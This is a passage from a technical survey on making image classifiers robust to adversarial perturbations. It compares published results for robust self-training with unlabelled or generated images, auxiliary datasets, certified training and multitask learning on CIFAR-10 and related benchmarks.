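Carmon and colleagues also measured certified accuracy, using randomized smoothing and replacing the adversarial perturbation in the loss with random noise. The extra images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% at a small l-infinity radius of 2/255.

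SVHN's extra pictures have true labels, so the experiment on SVHN can measure how much accuracy is lost by using pseudo-labels instead. This comparison isn't possible on CIFAR-10, because nobody has true labels for the added pictures. The attack budget on SVHN was 4/255, and the last column gives the certified accuracy for changes with an l2 norm of up to 0.435.

| SVHN training data | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
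|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled pictures | 75.3% | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| The same and 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 86.0% | 97.1% | 69.7% |
| The same and 531,000 with true labels | 86.4% | 97.5% | 70.0% |

The pseudo-labelled pictures added about 11 points of robust accuracy, 5 of certified accuracy and 2 of clean accuracy. True labels would have added less than half a point more on each measure. The test was favourable because the extra pictures show the same kind of house numbers as the originals and are easier to read, so only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

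In further CIFAR-10 experiments, Carmon and colleagues varied the number of unlabelled pictures. A fifth of them gave about half of the gain, which suggests diminishing returns. But using only 40,000 gave a worse result than using none, probably because the training settings had not been adjusted for so few, so the experiment is weak evidence for any trend. With 8,000 labelled pictures instead of 50,000, self-training still matched the best network trained on all the labels and no extra pictures. With 2,000, it was only about 2 points lower. These results slightly overstate how well the method works with few labels, because the classifier used to select the unlabelled pictures was trained on all 50,000 labels.

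### Recovering some clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but the added images made the drop smaller. The ordinary classifier that provided the pseudo-labels reached 96.0% clean accuracy. TRADES was about 11 points lower, and robust self-training was about 6 points lower.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for the improvement. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. In their setting, one set of weights makes no errors with or without an attacker, so any loss of clean accuracy must come from having too few examples. When there are fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the data, and the usual method picks the smallest. Adding altered copies of the examples, even with correct labels, changes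 which set is the smallest that fits, and the new set can be worse on ordinary inputs.

Self-training prevents this because the unlabelled examples keep the robust predictor's answers close to the ordinary predictor's on typical inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in this setting, robust self-training does not increase the ordinary error. A 6-point gap remains on CIFAR-10, so either neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions or half a million pictures are too few.

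### Fixed and moving targets

Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of using unlabelled pictures. The first, fixed targets, is nearly the same as robust self-training: an ordinary classifier provides pseudo-labels, and the network learns to give those labels to attacked pictures. The second, online targets, uses no pseudo-labels. At each step the network's current answer for the unaltered picture becomes the target for the attacked one:

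$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

The symbol θ̂ stands for a frozen copy of the current weights, so training can reduce the loss only by moving the model's output for the attacked image towards its output for the clean one.

Both methods rely on a split of the robust error much like the one behind TRADES, but this split replaces the boundary error with a smoothness error, the share of inputs on which an attacker can change the network's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The smoothness error is the larger part, and measuring or reducing it requires no labels. The photograph classifier of Mądry and colleagues got about 13% of unaltered test pictures wrong, and attacks fooled it on about another 41%.

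Uesato and colleagues tested the two methods by keeping the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and hiding those of another 32,000. Training on the labelled pictures alone gave a robust accuracy of 32.5% against a 20-step attack. Online targets added about 13 points. Combining the two methods gave 54.1%, and using true labels for all the pictures gave 55.5%. On SVHN, with 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled pictures and a smaller budget, the labelled pictures alone gave 66.0%, the combination gave 84.4%, and true labels for all the pictures gave 86.2%.

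They reported that the combination captured over 97% of the improvement from true labels on both data sets. Those percentages appear to be ratios of final accuracies. If improvement is measured from the baseline without unlabelled pictures, the combination captured 94% of it on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. The conclusion that most of the benefit comes from the pictures still holds.

The main result comes from training on CIFAR-10 with all its labels, plus images from Tiny Images. The TRADES row shows results for the published network, and the last column shows results under MultiTargeted, a considerably stronger attack.

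| Tiny Images added | Network depth | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (TRADES) | 34 layers | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 34 layers | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 34 layers | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 34 layers | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| 200,000 | 106 layers | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

With networks of the same depth, adding 200,000 pictures raised robust accuracy by 5 points against the weaker attack but by only 0.8 against the stronger one. The network trained on the added pictures was somewhat narrower than the TRADES network, which may have hidden part of the gain. The improvement of almost 4 points reported as a new record also required a network three times as deep. The researchers turned to deeper networks because the 34-layer one no longer fit its enlarged training set, so the added pictures may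 have made the extra depth useful. The table doesn't include a 106-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pictures and how much from the depth.

### When the labels are wrong

Uesato and colleagues also tested how many wrong pseudo-labels the method could tolerate. They used half of the CIFAR-10 training images to build labellers of varying quality and the other half for adversarial training, with 4,000 true labels and 16,000 pseudo-labels. The wrong labels were a weak classifier's mistakes in one version and random in the other.

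Robust accuracy hardly changed until about a fifth of the labels were wrong. With about half wrong, the network still beat the best baseline without unlabelled pictures by 8.0 points when the errors were random and by 6.3 points when they were a classifier's mistakes. Classifier mistakes harmed ordinary training much more, reducing clean accuracy by almost 0.8 points for each extra percentage point of wrong labels. This fits the idea that adversarial training uses the unlabelled pictures mainly to learn stability, for which the label hardly matters.

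In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) trained a labeller on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. It labelled only about 73% of the rest correctly, and more unlabelled pictures could not improve it because it never learned from them. The researchers then trained small networks on pseudo-labels of varying accuracy. Better labels raised both clean and robust accuracy, and label quality mattered more as the number of pseudo-labelled pictures grew.

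Their remedy is to use two networks to produce the pseudo-labels together. Each learns from the labelled pictures, and both are trained to agree on the unlabelled ones, so that one can correct the other's mistakes. With only this training, the two networks gradually become the same and make the same mistakes. To keep them different, each also trains on pictures altered to fool the other. The method raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels to between 80% and 90% on CIFAR-10, and from about 82% to around 90% on SVHN with 1,000 true labels. Adversarial training on the better labels gave higher clean and robust accuracy than robust self-training.

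The two sets of results differ less than they seem. A labeller that is wrong 27% of the time is past the range in which Uesato and colleagues found little effect. Zhang, Han and colleagues also used much smaller networks and tested them with PGD attacks of at most 20 steps, so their gains might shrink under a stronger attack. Wrong labels are a limit when true labels are scarce, but probably not the main one on full CIFAR-10, where the labeller is right on 96% of the test pictures.

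### When the pictures are wrong

An image that belongs to none of the classes has no correct label. In an extension of their theorem, Carmon and colleagues assumed that only a share α of the unlabelled examples is relevant and the rest are pure noise. The number of unlabelled examples needed then grows as 1/α². If half are relevant, the learner needs four times as many examples as it would if all were relevant, and so twice as many relevant ones. They proved that self-training cannot avoid this growth.

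Their experiments were more encouraging. They replaced part of the 500,000 selected pictures with random ones from Tiny Images and trained a smaller network on the mixture. A mixture with 80% selected pictures did nearly as well as the full set, and one with 50% still gave a noticeable gain. Entirely random pictures neither helped nor hurt the adversarially trained network, but certified accuracy fell below the baseline when 20% or fewer of the pictures were selected ones.

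Surprisingly, Uesato and colleagues got worse results with 500,000 extra pictures than with none, which they blamed on pictures from outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues had no such trouble with the same number, and the way they selected pictures may explain why. Uesato and colleagues kept only pictures whose search keywords matched a CIFAR-10 class, then ranked them by the confidence of a classifier trained only on the ten classes. The keyword filter left fewer candidates, so they had to include lower-ranked pictures to get 50,000 per class. Their classifier also had no category for pictures outside the ten classes, whereas Carmon and colleagues used an eleven-class classifier trained to reject them. This explanation is a guess, because the two groups also used different losses and networks.

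Even relevant pictures from the web improve robustness less than pictures from the original data set. In the experiment with 4,000 labels, 32,000 Tiny Images gave a robust accuracy of 48.6%, while 32,000 unlabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 itself gave 54.1%. The automatic selection of Tiny Images did not filter out drawings or pictures with several objects, which the people who made CIFAR-10 had rejected.

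### Labelled pictures with different classes

Labelled collections such as ImageNet offer a great many pictures, but mostly of the wrong classes. One way to use them is adversarial pre-training, which Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) proposed in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. The network first trains adversarially on ImageNet's own classes, and then continues with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The hope is that features which resist attack on one data set will also resist it on the other. (Pre-training can also use tasks that need no labels.)

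In the comparison by Carmon and colleagues, the network pretrained on ImageNet had a robust accuracy of 57.4%, while the network by Mądry and colleagues had 45.8%. An attack with 1,000 restarts, run on a tenth of the test pictures, lowered the pretrained network's accuracy to 52.9%. Pretraining helped, but half a million unlabelled pictures of the right kind improved robustness more than ImageNet's million-plus labelled ones.

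*Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (Lee and Lee, 2022) introduces BiaMAT, a method that trains a network on both data sets at once. The network has a shared encoder, which turns a picture into features, and a separate output section for each data set. The method depends on the distinction between robust and non-robust features. Robust features, such as the outline of a wing, still indicate the right class under attack. Non-robust features also predict the class, but an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes to the picture. Adversarial training teaches a network to use robust features and ignore non-robust ones.

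Lee and Lee argue that many data sets share non-robust features even when they look nothing alike. Adversarial training on house numbers could therefore teach the encoder to ignore features that would also cause errors on frogs. But it would also teach the encoder robust features of digits, which are useless for frogs and use up some of its capacity. Learning one task then harms performance on the other, which is called negative transfer.

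BiaMAT tries to get the benefit without the harm by sorting the added pictures:

1. Train on CIFAR-10 alone for a few passes and measure the network's average confidence on CIFAR-10 pictures.
2. Set a threshold at a fixed fraction of that average, such as 55%.
3. If the network's confidence that an added picture belongs to some CIFAR-10 class is above the threshold, train on the picture with its own label, using the second output section.
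4. If it is below, train the CIFAR-10 output to give all ten classes equal probability for that picture, even under attack.

Step 4 uses no information about what the picture shows, so the encoder should learn from it only which features to ignore. The total loss is the CIFAR-10 loss plus α times the loss on the added pictures, with α between 0 and 1 so that CIFAR-10 has priority. Lee and Lee support the argument with theorems about a simple model with one robust feature and many non-robust ones. The model assumes that the two data sets share all their features, so it cannot describe negative transfer, the problem that the sorting is meant to solve.

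Adding SVHN pictures with their own labels lowered AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.53% to 47.44%. Labelling every SVHN picture with equal probabilities for all classes instead brought it back to 48.53%. With CIFAR-100 pictures, accuracy was 48.48% using their own labels and 49.89% using equal probabilities. ImageNet pictures worked better with their own labels, giving 50.33% compared with 49.81% for equal probabilities. ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of animal and vehicle as CIFAR-10, so what the network learns from its labels carries over.

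Lee and Lee then compared BiaMAT with pseudo-labelling and pre-training on the same added data. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, where TRADES without added data scored 53.93%.

| Added data | Pseudo-labels | Adversarial pre-training | BiaMAT with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 50.81% | 42.36% | 55.48% |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 52.81% | not tested | 55.24% |
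| ImageNet | 53.79% | 55.30% | 56.64% |
| The 500,000 ImageNet pictures most like CIFAR-10 | 55.63% | not tested | not tested |

Giving CIFAR-10 labels to pictures of other things lowered robustness by up to 3 points, but labeling only the closest ImageNet pictures raised it by 1.7 points. Pre-training on ImageNet helped, while pre-training on CIFAR-100 did great harm, which Lee and Lee attribute to that data set's small size and different content. BiaMAT was the only one of the three methods that helped with every data set in the table, though it added only 0.01 points with SVHN. It also worked for other target tasks, raising AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 28.82% to 31.87% with ImageNet as the added data.

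Some of the gains depended heavily on the attack used to measure them. With plain adversarial training instead of TRADES, adding Places365 images raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack by 6.1 points, from 50.87% to 57.00%. Under AutoAttack the gain was less than 1 point, so testing only with PGD would have overstated the benefit of the added images.

Using more data sets did not increase robustness either. Again with plain adversarial training, AutoAttack accuracy was 50.08% with CIFAR-100 alone and 49.88% with CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a difference that could easily be chance. The ImageNet comparison is more convincing, as adding Places365 lowered accuracy from 50.78% to 49.58%. Lee and Lee suspect that weakly related images crowd out better ones within each small training batch. They checked this in ordinary training by adding noisy images to a clean set. These seemed to hurt slightly with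 small batches and help with large ones, but the differences were about as large as the variation between runs.

BiaMAT's best result, 56.64%, is about 3 points below the 59.53% that robust self-training reached under AutoAttack with a smaller network and no new human labels. Unlabeled images of the right classes therefore helped more than labeled images of other classes. But researchers could find matching images in the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and few other data sets have such a source.

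## Images made by generative models

When a data set has no larger collection to draw extra images from, researchers can train a generative model on the training set and add the images it produces to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way are now more robust than those trained with extra photographs from the web. The gain is smaller on some other data sets and depends on the quality of the generator and the length of training.

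### The procedure

Most of this work uses diffusion models. To train one, researchers add random noise to real pictures and train a network to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture appears. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used such a model, DDPM, as follows:

1. Train the diffusion model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and nothing else.
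2. Sample pictures from the diffusion model and label them with the classifier, until each class has 100,000.
3. Train a new network adversarially on the real and generated pictures together.

The method is robust self-training with generated images in place of Tiny Images. The classifier that provided the labels had 95.68% test accuracy. For two weaker generators, Gowal and colleagues sampled five million images and kept the 100,000 per class that the classifier scored highest.

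A classifier must label the images if the generative model is unconditional, meaning that it takes no class as input. With a class-conditional model, the input class serves as the label. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated images this way in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, using a newer diffusion model, EDM.

As in robust self-training, the loss is a weighted sum over the two sets of images. The mixing factor α is the share of real images in each batch. With α = 0.3, a training pass over 50,000 images uses 15,000 real and 35,000 generated ones. A pass therefore takes no longer than one over the 50,000 real images alone, however many images are generated. Over 400 passes, the network trains on each real image about 120 times and on each of a million generated images about 14 times.

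Researchers choose α, the share of real images, by trying several values and comparing robust accuracy on held-out images. Real images follow the true distribution and generated ones add variety, so the best share depends on the generator. It was 80% for very crude generated images. Wang and colleagues used 30% with a million EDM images and 20% with larger generated sets.

### Whether generated pictures can add anything

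The generator has learned only from the training set, so its pictures cannot contain information about frogs or trucks that the training set lacks. In the two-cloud model, this means that generated examples don't help. If a learner fits a normal distribution to four labelled examples and draws a million new ones from it, the new examples scatter around the average of the original four. Averaging them therefore gives almost exactly the old weights and the old robust error of about 71%. A better generator would still be subject to the lower bound from Schmidt and colleagues, which covers every way of learning from a given number of examples, including training a generator first.

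Generated pictures can therefore help only if adversarial training fails to use some of the information in the real ones. This seems to happen with photographs. Gowal and colleagues trained a network only on DDPM pictures, and it reached 58.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same network reached 54.4% when trained only on the real pictures, although all the information in the generated pictures came from the real ones.

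They also checked whether the generator was copying its training pictures. They pooled 10,000 generated pictures with 10,000 training and 10,000 test pictures, and used the features of an image network to find the nearest neighbour of each generated one. For DDPM, 29.3% of the neighbours were training pictures and 29.2% were test pictures, which were not used to train it. If the generator were copying, almost all the neighbours would have been training pictures. Blending pairs of training pictures came close to copying, with 90.3% of the neighbours being training pictures and only 3.9% test pictures. This may be why blending did so little for robustness in earlier experiments.

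### Conditions under which they help

Gowal and colleagues gave two sets of conditions under which training on generated images is as good as training on the true distribution. If the network's capacity is limited, it is enough that the ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly and that the generated images have exactly the same distribution as real ones, because the two training problems are then identical.

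With unlimited capacity, the distributions need not match. The classifier must still be right on realistic pictures, and two further conditions replace the matching distributions:

- **Coverage.** The generator has some chance of producing a picture arbitrarily close to any realistic one.
- **No conflicting labels.** The generator never produces a picture that lies within the attack budget of a realistic one but gets a different label from the classifier.

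A network that fits every generated picture perfectly, even under attack, must also be robust on real pictures, provided the realistic pictures are among those generated. This holds even if most of the generated pictures are nonsense.

To test this idea, Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pictures of each class and drew a million samples, which look like coloured blurs. Adding them to the training data raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 55.4%. The gain is about two and a half times the spread between repeated runs, but it comes from the best of several mixing ratios, so the evidence is modest. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment either, because the blurs vary along only 200 directions in a 3,072-dimensional space and so cannot come arbitrarily close to most photographs.

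The conditions are also much stricter than necessary. When Gowal and colleagues labelled the DDPM images with a classifier that was 74.5% accurate, the network still reached 58.2% robust accuracy, compared with 60.7% when a more accurate classifier supplied the labels. In another test, they treated one generator's images as the real data and trained networks on a mix of 99% blurry images and 1% images from that generator. The largest network beat the smallest by 17 points, which fits the theoretical claim that capacity can make up for a poor generator.

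Other theories relate the benefit to the generator's quality. One measure of quality is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would give generated images the same distribution as real ones. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), Sehwag and colleagues proved that a classifier's robustness on real images differs from its robustness on generated images by at most a distance of this type, computed within each class. They define robustness as the average distance to the nearest error, so the bound does not directly limit robust accuracy at a fixed maximum perturbation size.

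Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that a good generator helps greatly when the attack is strong, and that even a poor one helps to some extent. The two-cloud model makes the first result plausible, because in that model the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square of the attack budget. Xing (2025), in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, extended the theory to two-layer networks, which are still far simpler than image classifiers.

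### The scores on CIFAR-10

The table gives results at the usual budget of 8/255. WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network with 28 layers and 36 million weights, and WRN-70-16 has 70 layers and 267 million weights.

| Generator | Pictures added | Network | Training passes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | WRN-70-16 | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| DDPM | 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 85.97% | 60.73% |
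| DDPM | 1 million | WRN-70-16 | 400 | 86.94% | 63.62% |
| DDPM, with CutMix | 1 million | WRN-70-16 | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| DDPM | 100 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,000 | 87.50% | 63.44% |
| DDPM | 100 million | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| EDM | 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| EDM | 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| EDM | 1 million | WRN-70-16 | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
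| EDM | 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The CutMix row comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). This paper and the one by Gowal and colleagues grew out of the same preprint, so their nearly identical results for a million DDPM pictures don't independently confirm each other. CutMix replaces part of one picture with a patch from another. Earlier researchers had found such alterations useless in adversarial training, but Rebuffi and colleagues gained about 3 points, without any added pictures, by also averaging the network's weights during training. CutMix was less useful with generated pictures. It added 0.6 points to the larger network in the table and nothing to the smaller one, and with EDM pictures it lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 points.

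With 500,000 real images from Tiny Images, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 65.9% robust accuracy using WRN-70-16, over 2 points more than with a million DDPM images. A million EDM images gave only slightly lower robust accuracy than the real images, and higher clean accuracy (92.0% compared with 90.5%). Fifty million EDM images gave almost 5 points more robust accuracy than the real images, although with longer training.

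More recent work has kept the same procedure and changed the network or the scale. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists a vision transformer trained on 50 million EDM images that has 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. Using the diffusion model's internal features as an additional training signal raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 72.03%. Bartoldson and colleagues used scaling laws to choose the 300 million images for their leading network.

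Generated images also help against attacks not used in training. A network trained without them, and only against l-infinity attacks, had 62.3% accuracy against an l2 attack with a budget of 0.5. A slightly shallower network trained with 20 million generated images had 70.3%.

### More pictures

Entries in the table of scores differ in the number of images, the length of training and often the network. To isolate the effect of the number of images, Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs in every run. The table for these runs compares AutoAttack accuracy at the best point in training with accuracy at the end.

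| EDM pictures added | Best | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Half a million generated images were enough to remove robust overfitting and gave more than 80% of the total gain. Increasing the number to 50 million added less than 2 points. Part of that rise may not be due to the number of images, because Wang and colleagues filtered the one-million set by classifier confidence but not the larger sets.

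The flattening results partly from the fixed training length. At 35,000 generated pictures per pass, 400 passes use only 14 million of them, so most of the 50-million set was never used. With 20 million pictures, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised final accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Nearly all of this gain came by 1,600 passes. Without generated pictures, extending training from 400 to 800 passes lowered even the best accuracy, from 54.6% to 53.1%.

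A large set of images is therefore useful mainly because it allows longer training. After 400 passes, the network trained on 20 million images was about 0.9 points ahead of the one trained on 1 million. After 800 passes, the lead was about 1.7 points, though the networks in that comparison also differed in batch size.

### Better pictures

The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It compares the means and covariances of the features that an image network extracts from real and generated pictures. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. Gowal and colleagues compared five generators, using a million pictures from each to train WRN-28-10. The last column gives the share of generated pictures whose nearest neighbour was another generated picture. The ideal share is about a third.

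| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy | Nearest to another generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution per class | 117.62 | 55.37% | 99.7% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% | 75.9% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | 70.2% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% | 44.7% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% | 41.5% |

Networks trained on images from better generators were mostly more robust, but training on StyleGAN2 images gave a robust accuracy 2.6 points lower than training on DDPM images, despite StyleGAN2's better FID. FID does not penalize memorization, so a generator that returned the training set would score almost perfectly. The neighbour test ranks the five generators in the same order as robust accuracy. BigGAN's images had too little variety, so a network trained only on them withstood attacks on about 95% of new BigGAN images but only 43% of real ones.

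Wang and colleagues varied the image quality of a single generator by changing the number of denoising steps. They trained each network for 400 epochs with a million generated images.

| Denoising steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
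| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Replacing very poor images with good ones added about 5 points of robust accuracy, but further improvements in FID added little. Class-conditional images made in 10 steps have a worse FID than unconditional ones made in 20, yet they gave higher robust accuracy, probably because a classifier's mistakes do not affect their labels.

A million EDM images gave WRN-28-10 almost the same robust accuracy as 100 million DDPM images, with a fifth of the training passes. But the DDPM images were unconditional, and class conditioning accounts for about 0.9 points of EDM's score. The rest of EDM's advantage comes from better images and other differences between the two training set-ups.

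Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated pictures help. They point to earlier evidence that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones. In their measurements, a network trained with generated pictures needed 11 directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 for a network trained without them. This suggests that generated pictures lead the network to learn simpler features, but the difference is small, and Huang and colleagues leave the idea for future work.

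### Certified robustness

A better attack can lower any of these scores, so *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) tests whether generated images also raise certified accuracy. Its networks limit how much the class scores can change for a given change in the input. If the top class's lead is too large for any change within the budget to erase, the prediction is provably safe. Unlike randomized smoothing, this method doesn't require running the network repeatedly on noisy copies of the input.

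They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with 30% real images and 70% EDM-generated images. The table gives certified accuracy after the longest training they tried, using the largest network for LOT and GloroNet. The perturbation budget is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm for the first three rows and 36/255 in the l2 norm for the others.

| Network | No added pictures | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
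|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity-dist Net | 34.00% | 37.53% | 37.20% | 37.03% |
| SortNet with dropout | 39.05% | 40.70% | 40.23% | 40.65% |
| SortNet without dropout | 36.50% | 41.76% | 41.52% | 41.78% |
| LOT | 64.39% | 68.93% | 69.05% | 69.03% |
| GloroNet | 65.21% | 68.05% | 68.12% | 68.11% |

Every network improved, but the number of generated images hardly mattered. Altstidl and colleagues note that changing only the random seed can shift the result by half a point to a point, which is more than most of the differences between using 1, 5 and 10 million images. Longer training had the most consistent effect, as it did in adversarial training.

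Generated pictures helped most in networks with a large generalisation gap, measured here as clean accuracy on the training pictures minus clean accuracy on the test pictures. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. Removing it from SortNet, in shorter runs than those in the table, widened the gap from 4.2 to 12.9 points, and the benefit of generated pictures rose from 1.6 to 4.3 points. Across different settings of one network, the benefit grew roughly linearly with the gap. The lines for the four kinds of network had similar slopes but different starting points, so the gap alone cannot predict the benefit for a new kind.

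The largest gain, 5.28 points, overstates the progress. It came from adding generated images to the training data of SortNet without dropout, but SortNet trained without those images does better with dropout. The improvement over the best earlier result in the literature was 1.39 points in the l-infinity norm and 3.95 in the l2 norm.

### Other data sets

Gains in adversarial training vary widely between data sets. The table shows accuracy under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. Results use a million added images unless otherwise noted. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

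| Data set | Network | No added pictures | DDPM | EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 30.03% | 33.49% | 38.69% (50 million: 42.67%) |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 60.90% | 61.85% (50 million: 64.01%) |
| TinyImageNet, generator trained on it alone | WRN-28-10 | 21.56% | not tested | 23.40% |
| TinyImageNet, generator trained on ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 21.56% | 26.66% | 31.30% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 44.44% | 45.30% (5 million) | not tested |

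On SVHN, the better generator added only about 1 point over DDPM at a million images, although it reduced FID from 4.89 to 1.39. On TinyImageNet, a generator trained only on that dataset added less than 2 points, while one trained on all of ImageNet added almost 10. The objection about new information does not apply to the second generator, because it had learned from many photographs outside the classifier's training set.

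The gain on ImageNet was small and shrank with longer training, from 2.3 points after 100 passes to 0.9 after 200. With the smaller ResNet-50 it was only 0.2 points. ImageNet already has more than a million real pictures, so a shortage of examples may matter less.

In 2026, Huang and colleagues found larger gains on ImageNet using four million pictures from a newer generator. Robust accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.3% for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and from 51.6% to 54.9% for a vision transformer. Both networks started from weights pretrained on a large collection of other images, so these results do not show how much the generated pictures would help a network trained on ImageNet alone.

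## Whether learning more tasks makes a network harder to attack

Researchers can train a network on auxiliary tasks, such as estimating how far away every object is, instead of adding pictures. Mao, Gupta and colleagues argued in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that this makes a network harder to attack even without adversarial training. A larger study two years later found the benefit in only some settings.

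### One encoder and several heads

A network for several tasks usually has a shared encoder F, as in BiaMAT, and a separate head D_c for each task c, which turns the encoder's features into that task's answer. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the task losses:

$$L_{\text{all}}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{M} \lambda_c\, \ell\big(D_c(F(x)),\, y_c\big)$$

Here M is the number of tasks, y_c is the correct answer for task c, and λ_c is that task's weight. Each head learns only from its own task, but the encoder learns from all of them. An auxiliary task can therefore change the target task's answers only by changing the encoder.

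Most of the experiments use tasks that require a prediction for every pixel. Semantic segmentation labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, and depth estimation predicts each pixel's distance from the camera. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap is divided by the area covered by at least one of them, and mIoU is the average of these ratios.

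An attacker can try to raise the loss on one task (a single-task attack) or the combined loss on all tasks (a multi-task attack). If the auxiliary tasks are there only to protect the target task, the single-task attack is the relevant test, because the attacker has no reason to use any of the perturbation budget on the auxiliary tasks.

### Why gradients might cancel

Mao and colleagues measure vulnerability by how much an attack can change the loss on an average picture. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about δ·∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The most an attacker can gain with an l2 budget of ε is therefore

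$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \delta\cdot\nabla L = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L\|_2$$

so a network with a shorter gradient is less vulnerable. With M equally weighted tasks, the gradient of the combined loss is the average of the task gradients r₁, …, r_M. Suppose that each has an average squared length of σ², and that any two have a correlation of ρ, meaning that r_i·r_j averages ρσ². Expanding the square gives M terms of σ² and M(M − 1) terms of ρσ²:

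$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} r_i\Big\|_2^2 = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}$$

Vulnerability scales as the square root of this. The table gives its value relative to a single task.

| Number of tasks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 1 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

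If the tasks' gradients are uncorrelated, they partly cancel when averaged, so a change to the input that hurts one task does little to the others. With a correlation of 0.5, four tasks give most of the possible benefit. If the gradients are identical, extra tasks give no benefit.

The theorem covers only attacks on all the tasks at once. With four uncorrelated tasks, such an attack raises each task's loss by half as much as an attack of the same size on that task alone. But an attacker who cares about only one task can still follow that task's gradient, and the derivation doesn't show that this gradient gets shorter. Training on several tasks might shorten it by changing the encoder, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

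The theorem also assumes that all the task gradients have about the same length. If two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 3, their average has length √(1 + 9)/2 = 1.58, so adding the second task makes the combined loss more vulnerable than the first task's loss alone. In this example, the second task reduces vulnerability only if its gradient is less than 1.73 times as long as the first.

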